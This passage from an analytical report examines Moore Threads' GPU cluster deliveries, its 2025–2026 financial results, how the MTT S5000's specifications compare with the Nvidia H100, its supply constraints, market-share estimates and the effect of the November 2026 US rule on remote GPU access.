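| Two in Qinghai, one in Guangxi | 10,000 each | Partners include provincial units of China Mobile and China Unicom | Agreements announced in July 2024; outcome unclear |
| Unnamed customer | 20,000 | Not disclosed | Installed and switched on by December 2026 |
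| JD Cloud | 100,000 | JD Cloud, a private company | Announced in September 2026 |

The 2024 projects had the most visible links to the state. China Mobile's fund was already a shareholder when the operator's Qinghai unit signed its agreement. But these were strategic agreements, which can come well before a firm order or never lead to one. Moore Threads' accounts make it unlikely that all three clusters were complete by September 2025. Its revenue from the start of 2024 until then was about 1.2 billion yuan. Even if all of it had come from these projects, it would amount to only about 41,000 yuan for each of the 30,000 cards. One cluster, or parts of several, could still have gone ahead.

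The evidence for the 20,000-card cluster is much better. It comes from Moore Threads' *关于面向大模型训练的20,000卡全功能GPU产品交付及智算集群点亮进展的自愿性披露公告* (2026), a stock exchange filing for whose accuracy the directors are legally responsible. At eight to a server, the cards would fill 2,500 servers. The customer led the construction, and Moore Threads supplied only the GPUs. The customer reported that the cluster is switched on, which means only that the hardware has power and responds, not that anyone has trained a large model on it. Moore Threads described the switch-on as one stage of the customer's project.

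With the customer still unnamed, the cluster can't count as evidence of either state or private demand.

JD Cloud is easier to classify, because it belongs to JD.com, a private online retailer. Its cluster is still only planned, and building all of it would take five times as many cards as Moore Threads has ever delivered to one site. That would be strong evidence of demand from outside the public sector, though JD Cloud may also have chosen Chinese GPUs because it can't rely on getting Nvidia's.

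### The 2-trillion-yuan plan and idle centres

Public demand could soon grow much larger. Press reports in June 2026 described an NDRC plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan on computing centres over five years and link them in a single national grid by 2028. Chinese suppliers would provide 80% of the core technology.

The average of 400 billion yuan a year is almost six times the value of the whole Chinese market for data-centre GPUs in 2024, which was about 69 billion yuan according to a Frost & Sullivan estimate in the Moore Threads sponsor's letter. But much of the 2 trillion yuan would have to pay for land, buildings, power and networks. If half went on computing hardware, Chinese suppliers won 80% of that, and Moore Threads won 1% of their share, the company would get 8 billion yuan over five years, as much as it raised in its share sale.

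On paper, the 80% target is looser than the ban on foreign chips in state-funded data centres. "Core technology" could cover processors, servers, networking and software, so depending on how officials count, a centre might reach 80% with Chinese servers and software while still using some foreign GPUs. Or they might apply both rules and allow no foreign GPUs.

The best argument against the plan is that China has already built computing centres that are largely unused. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025 that, according to Chinese media, up to 80% of the country's new computing capacity stood idle. In July, Reuters reported that data centres were running at only 20% to 30% of capacity and that the government was planning a network to sell the surplus. Many local governments and investors had rushed to build after ChatGPT made AI fashionable, often without knowing who would rent the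 machines. At that level of use, the hypothetical 500-million-yuan centre would lose money every year.

These figures are old for such a fast-moving market. The sharp rise in the H200's price and the queues for Chinese chips show that good AI hardware is scarce in late 2026. The older centres may still have spare capacity, because a developer who needs a large modern cluster can't use a few hundred weak cards in a remote province instead.

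Supporters of a national grid reply that much of the waste comes from poor matching between users and centres. A company in Shanghai may be short of computing power while a centre in Gansu has spare cards, and neither knows about the other. A shared platform could send the company's job to whichever centre had room. This should work well for jobs that fit on a few servers and don't need an instant answer, such as processing a batch of documents overnight.

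Pooling works much less well for training large models. Ten centres with 200 idle cards each can't work as a 2,000-card cluster, because long-distance links are too slow. The centres also use different makes of chip, so software has to be adapted to move between them. Pooling can find users for spare capacity, but it doesn't fix badly planned centres.

A successful grid would let customers who would never have bought Moore Threads' cards rent them for short periods, and the company's software would improve with use. But by putting idle cards to work, the grid would also reduce the need to buy new ones.

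## The claim to replace Nvidia, tested against results

Moore Threads pitches itself differently to investors and developers, but it talks to both about replacing foreign technology. In the prospectus's opening letter, Zhang Jianzhong tells investors that independent Chinese GPUs have great strategic significance, and promises to keep responding to the national strategy of making key technologies "independent and controllable". Moore Threads put the same phrase in the names of all three chip projects funded by the share sale. The phrase is easy to adopt, and it lets officials and state funds see at once how the projects fit their policy.

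Zhang was bolder with developers. He told a conference in Beijing in December 2025 that "there will be no more need to wait for advanced products from overseas," Nikkei Asia reported. But Moore Threads had yet to mass-produce Huashan and Lushan, the two chips he was presenting, so developers still had to wait for the company's own products. State media have taken up the theme for foreign readers. Chi put "Nvidia alternative" in a Global Times headline, although the article presents the phrase as a common nickname, not as the newspaper's own judgement.

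The prospectus is more modest. In it, Moore Threads admits that it trails Nvidia in technology and customers, describes CUDA as a monopoly, and lists its lack of money as a weakness. The company puts Nvidia's annual research spending at $12.9 billion, roughly 70 times its own.

These statements can all be true, because "replacement" can mean a product as good as Nvidia's or one that is good enough to use when Nvidia's is unavailable. Strong sales in a protected market are evidence only that the product is good enough.

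### Sales and profit

Moore Threads' revenue rose from 438 million yuan in 2024 to 1.506 billion in 2025 and 3.289 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Data-centre products made up 97.5% of sales in the first half of 2026, so the growth came in Nvidia's main market rather than in gaming cards.

The most striking figure in the latest results, revenue growth of 1,774% in the third quarter, is much less informative. The annual results that the company published in April under its Chinese name, 摩尔线程 (2026), show how uneven 2025 was:

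| Quarter | Revenue (million yuan) | Net profit | Profit without one-off items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 289 | −112 | −136 |
| Q2 2025 | 413 | −158 | −181 |
| Q3 2025 | 83 | −453 | −470 |
| Q4 2025 | 721 | −277 | −302 |
| Q1 2026 | 738 | 29 | −54 |
| Q2 2026 | 998 | −41 | −97 |
| Q3 2026 | 1,552 | 49 | 20 |

Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was almost 19 times the 83 million yuan of a year earlier, but only about twice that of the fourth quarter of 2025. Moore Threads records a sale when the customer signs for the goods, and in the first half of 2025 a single customer accounted for 57% of sales. If a customer had signed for one 200-million-yuan delivery in July 2025 instead of June, year-on-year growth would have been 448% instead of 1,774%, with no difference in the underlying business.

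Moore Threads' profit of 38 million yuan for the first nine months of 2026 depended on one-off items. Chinese listed companies also publish a figure that excludes such items, including certain grants and gains on financial investments, and by that measure Moore Threads lost 131 million yuan. In the first quarter, 70 million yuan of grants and 13 million of investment gains turned a loss into a profit. Operating costs still exceeded revenue over the nine months, according to 卜 in *摩尔线程Q3营收同比增长1773.9%，归母净利润4926万元扭亏为盈*. In the third quarter, however, the company made 20 million yuan even without the one-off items.

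Moore Threads forecast in its prospectus that its first annual profit would come in 2027 at the earliest. 杨 (2026), in *摩尔线程2026年第三季度营收达15.5亿元，同比增长1773.9%*, presents the latest results as well ahead of that target. The results are better than the company led investors to expect, but the forecast was for a full year. Over the twelve months to September 2026, Moore Threads still lost about 240 million yuan, and whether it makes a profit for 2026 now depends on the fourth quarter.

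The forecast also assumed revenue of 5.983 billion yuan and a 61% gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of the goods sold. The margin was 61.9% in the first nine months of 2025, but fell to 53.7% in the same period of 2026 and to about 50% in the third quarter alone. At the forecast revenue, a 50% margin would reduce gross profit by about 660 million yuan. That would turn the small profit Moore Threads expected into a loss, unless its other costs are lower than it assumed.

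The fall in margin may reflect changes in product mix, supply costs, customers or prices, but the accounts don't separate these causes. The fall is a little surprising when buyers are queuing for chips, since a seller in that position can usually raise prices faster than its costs rise.

The company's market value has fallen from more than 300 billion yuan around the start of 2026 to about 128 billion at the share price 张 gave in early December. That is still about 32 times the past year's revenue, so shareholders are paying mostly for future growth.

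### What the S5000 can do

In its April results, Moore Threads says the MTT S5000 is comparable to international flagship products. The table compares the S5000's figures with Nvidia's published specifications for the H100, which went on sale in 2022.

| | MTT S5000 | Nvidia H100 |
|---|---|---|
| AI arithmetic (trillion operations a second) | 1,000, precision not stated | About 990 at 16-bit, 1,980 at 8-bit |
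| 32-bit arithmetic (trillion operations a second) | 32 | 67 |
| Memory | 80 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6 TB a second | 3.35 TB a second |
| Links between cards | About 800 GB a second | 900 GB a second |

How the S5000 compares with the H100 depends on the unstated numerical precision. AI chips work faster when they store each number in fewer bits, and the S5000 supports 8-bit arithmetic. On paper, the S5000 matches the H100 if the figure of 1,000 refers to 16-bit numbers, but is about half as fast if it refers to 8-bit numbers.

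The 32-bit arithmetic figures come from the prospectus and are a poor guide to AI performance. On that measure, Nvidia's newer B200 is only about a fifth faster than the H100, but the gap in AI work is far larger.

Memory bandwidth is a clearer weakness. A language model reads its parameters from memory to produce each word or fragment of a word. A 70 GB model can therefore produce at most about 23 fragments a second for a single user on an S5000, compared with 48 on an H100 and 69 on an H200. Operators narrow the gap by serving many users at once, because one reading of the parameters then serves all of them. Even so, the S5000 is at a disadvantage in inference, the market where Chinese policy protects it most.

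The evidence on training also comes from the company. Zhang said in December 2025 that models trained on a KUAE cluster had done better on benchmarks than models trained on Nvidia's Hopper chips with the same data, according to TMTPost's *China’s Moore Threads Courts Developers as it Takes Aim at Nvidia*. These internal tests apparently measured the quality of the finished models. Two chips that do the same arithmetic correctly should produce models of about the same quality, even if one takes three times as long. So the result, if it is right, is good evidence that the hardware and software calculate reliably, but not evidence of their speed or cost.

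In July 2026 the company demonstrated training a model with 236 billion parameters on more than 25 trillion tokens (fragments of text), according to TechNode. It was a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. If it used a tenth of them, training would take roughly 3.5 trillion trillion operations, and 1,000 S5000s running at 40% of their stated speed would need a little over three months. A job of that size is plausible for Moore Threads' clusters. To compare those clusters with Nvidia's, a buyer would need to know how many cards the company used, how long the run took and how often it broke down.

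杨 reports a stronger claim for inference, that a system built around the S5000 gives better value for money than advanced foreign ones and already serves real traffic for a leading model developer. Some of the system's processors handle the user's prompt and others generate the answer. The system also combines different types of hardware, so it is hard to tell how much of the result is due to the S5000. The claim about value also depends on prices, which 杨 does not give.

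Huashan, the next AI chip, should be better than the S5000. Zhang said that it beats Nvidia's Hopper generation in arithmetic, memory and connection speed. By the company's own comparison, it trails Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, in peak arithmetic and in the links between chips. TMTPost noted that Reuters could not verify the claims. Huashan was also not yet in mass production, and its claimed performance can't count in favour of the S5000. For most Chinese buyers, the more relevant rival is the H200, a Hopper chip, because they can't legally buy Blackwell's best models. If Huashan performs as Zhang described and arrives in quantity, it could be a substitute for the Nvidia chips that China has been rationing.

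### Who makes the chips

Moore Threads does not identify its foundry or its memory supplier. The prospectus refers to the main source of silicon wafers only as "Supplier L". It was the company's largest supplier in 2022 and 2023, with sales of 289 million and 131 million yuan, but was no longer among the top five in 2024 or the first half of 2025. Supplier L may have stopped serving Moore Threads after the United States added the company to its Entity List in October 2023. Other possible explanations are that Moore Threads bought fewer wafers between two generations of chip, or paid in advance for wafers that had yet to arrive.

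SMIC is the obvious candidate to make the S5000. According to Nikkei Asia, it can reportedly supply 7-nanometre AI chips steadily and is said to be making chips for other Chinese companies. (A smaller number of nanometres means newer manufacturing technology, and Nvidia's suppliers are well below seven.) This does not show that SMIC makes chips for Moore Threads. If it does, Moore Threads has to compete with larger customers for production.

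Waits of more than a year for the latest chips are better evidence of a shortage than SMIC's reported utilisation of 98%. That figure, from an analyst at Maybank, a Malaysian bank, suggests that SMIC has little room for new orders, but it probably covers the whole company, including production lines for much simpler chips. It doesn't measure how many AI chips SMIC can make or how many of them work.

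Memory may be in equally short supply. The prospectus lists a "Supplier N" for memory chips without further detail. The S5000's memory capacity and bandwidth suggest that it uses high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips. Few companies can make it, and the United States has restricted its sale to China since December 2024.

Moore Threads' accounts contain some indirect evidence of supply trouble in 2025. In the first half of the year it sold 1.4 server cards for every one it produced, so it was using up stock. It bought only 81 million yuan of materials, compared with 521 million in the whole of 2024, while its advance payments to suppliers doubled to 1.13 billion. One would expect this if the company had paid for chips and was waiting for them. A shortage of goods to sell may therefore have partly caused the collapse in third-quarter revenue, though a gap between large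 orders would explain it equally well.

Supplies have since improved, but securing them has taken a lot of cash. At the end of September 2026, Moore Threads had 2.6 billion yuan in advance payments and 3.36 billion in inventory, together almost twice its revenue for the first nine months of the year. Its operations used 3.3 billion yuan of cash over the same period, more than 40% of what it had raised in its share sale. The company attributed the spending to higher production and strategic stockpiling, according to 上海证券报's *单季扣非净利润转正 境内外机构加仓国产GPU龙头* (2026).

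At the third quarter's rate of sales, the inventory would last about 13 months. That is a sensible reserve for a company that could lose its suppliers to further sanctions, and some of the stock may have gone into the 20,000-card cluster. But any S5000s still unsold when Huashan arrives may lose much of their value. Cambricon has built up even more stock, worth 11.7 billion yuan, so the stockpiling probably reflects conditions across the industry and not just weak demand for Moore Threads' cards.

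### Market share

Estimates of Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market vary widely:

| Period | Nvidia's share | Source and type of estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 66% | Bernstein, a research firm |
| 2025 | 55% | An analyst at Hutong Research |
| First half of 2026 | 34% | IDC, share of shipments |
| 2026 | 8% | Bernstein, forecast from around the start of the year |

Part of the variation may come from whether market share is measured by cards sold or by revenue. If Nvidia sells 100 cards at 200,000 yuan each and Chinese companies sell 200 at 50,000, Nvidia has a third of the market by cards sold and two thirds by revenue. Its share of computing power could be different again. Bernstein's 8% is also a forecast, which Nikkei Asia took from Chinese media reports. IDC's figure for the first half suggests the forecast was too low, unless Nvidia's sales collapsed later in the year or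 the two firms count different products.

Bernstein expected Chinese suppliers, including Huawei and Cambricon, to reach a combined market share of about 80% in 2026. Frost & Sullivan, a consultancy, put the Chinese AI chip market at 142.5 billion yuan in 2024, which gives Moore Threads a share of only about 0.3%. That share roughly doubles if measured against the consultancy's narrower estimate of 69 billion yuan for data-centre GPUs. If the wider market has grown as Frost & Sullivan predicted, Moore Threads had about 0.7% in 2025 and a little over 1% in the first nine months of 2026. These figures are rough, but even a large error would leave the company far from replacing Nvidia by itself.

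Its results also look less exceptional beside those of other listed Chinese chipmakers:

| Company | Revenue, first nine months of 2026 (million yuan) | Net profit (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Cambricon | 9,526 | 3,715 |
| Moore Threads | 3,289 | 38 |
| MetaX (company estimate) | 2,541–3,106 | 587–717 |

Moore Threads grew fastest of the three in the third quarter, partly because it started from a very low base. Cambricon sells nearly three times as much, and MetaX earns far more on slightly lower sales. Huawei, probably the largest Chinese supplier, is missing from the table because it isn't publicly traded.

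### Do American controls help or hurt?

Critics of the US export controls argue that they speed up the replacement of Nvidia by giving Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise buy from it. Supporters reply that China's shortage of chips shows the controls are working. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is a useful test because it removed a source of computing power that Chinese companies depended on.

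Since 2022 these companies had increasingly rented Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, which supplied about 30% of their AI computing power, according to an estimate reported by Kok and colleagues. Under the new rule, a data centre outside the United States needs an American licence to use advanced US chips if it provides "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered in China or have a Chinese parent company (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, said the aim was to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through third countries (BIS, 2026).

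Signs of disruption came quickly. Tencent warned that a future version of its Hunyuan model could take longer to develop, and Alibaba said it might scale back its long-term plans for data centres. Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian site that was to serve ByteDance. At least two of Nvidia's server partners suspended deliveries in South-east Asia. The suspended deliveries and paused loan are stronger evidence of disruption than the statements from Tencent and Alibaba, which have an interest in blaming regulators for delays.

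The critics argue that companies which treated Chinese chips as a back-up now have reason to make them a priority. Tan Kong Yam, an economist at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, told Kok and colleagues that China had learned not to depend on the goodwill of American executives. Engineers who rented Nvidia chips abroad could keep writing for CUDA. Losing that access gives them a reason to learn MUSA or one of its Chinese rivals.

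So the rule probably does increase demand for Moore Threads' products. The dispute is over whether Chinese factories can meet it. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress, a think-tank in Washington, expected the overseas computing power available to Chinese firms to grow by the equivalent of 1.8 million H100s in 2027. If an S5000 does half the work of an H100, replacing that growth would take 3.6 million cards, 180 times as many as Moore Threads has supplied for its largest cluster. All the Chinese chipmakers together would struggle to find that much extra capacity in a year, and many of them need the same foundry.

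The rule also restricts supply directly by narrowing the ways foundries and packaging firms can show that an advanced chip from a designer without US approval falls outside the controls. That makes it harder for Chinese designers to have chips made abroad and leaves them more dependent on domestic factories. Critics who point to the customers Chinese chipmakers gain from the controls should also consider the chips those companies can't get made.

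Supporters have the stronger case for the next year or so, because orders can move to Chinese suppliers much faster than anyone can build a chip factory. Critics have the stronger case over five or ten years, because the extra orders pay for research and give foundries a reason to expand. Moore Threads' sales so far don't show which side is right, since its latest accounts end seven weeks before the new rule took effect. Deliveries in 2027 will be more informative. If they rise sharply while waiting times shorten, Chinese suppliers are closing the gap left by the controls. If deliveries barely change while prices and waiting times rise, the controls are still holding China back.
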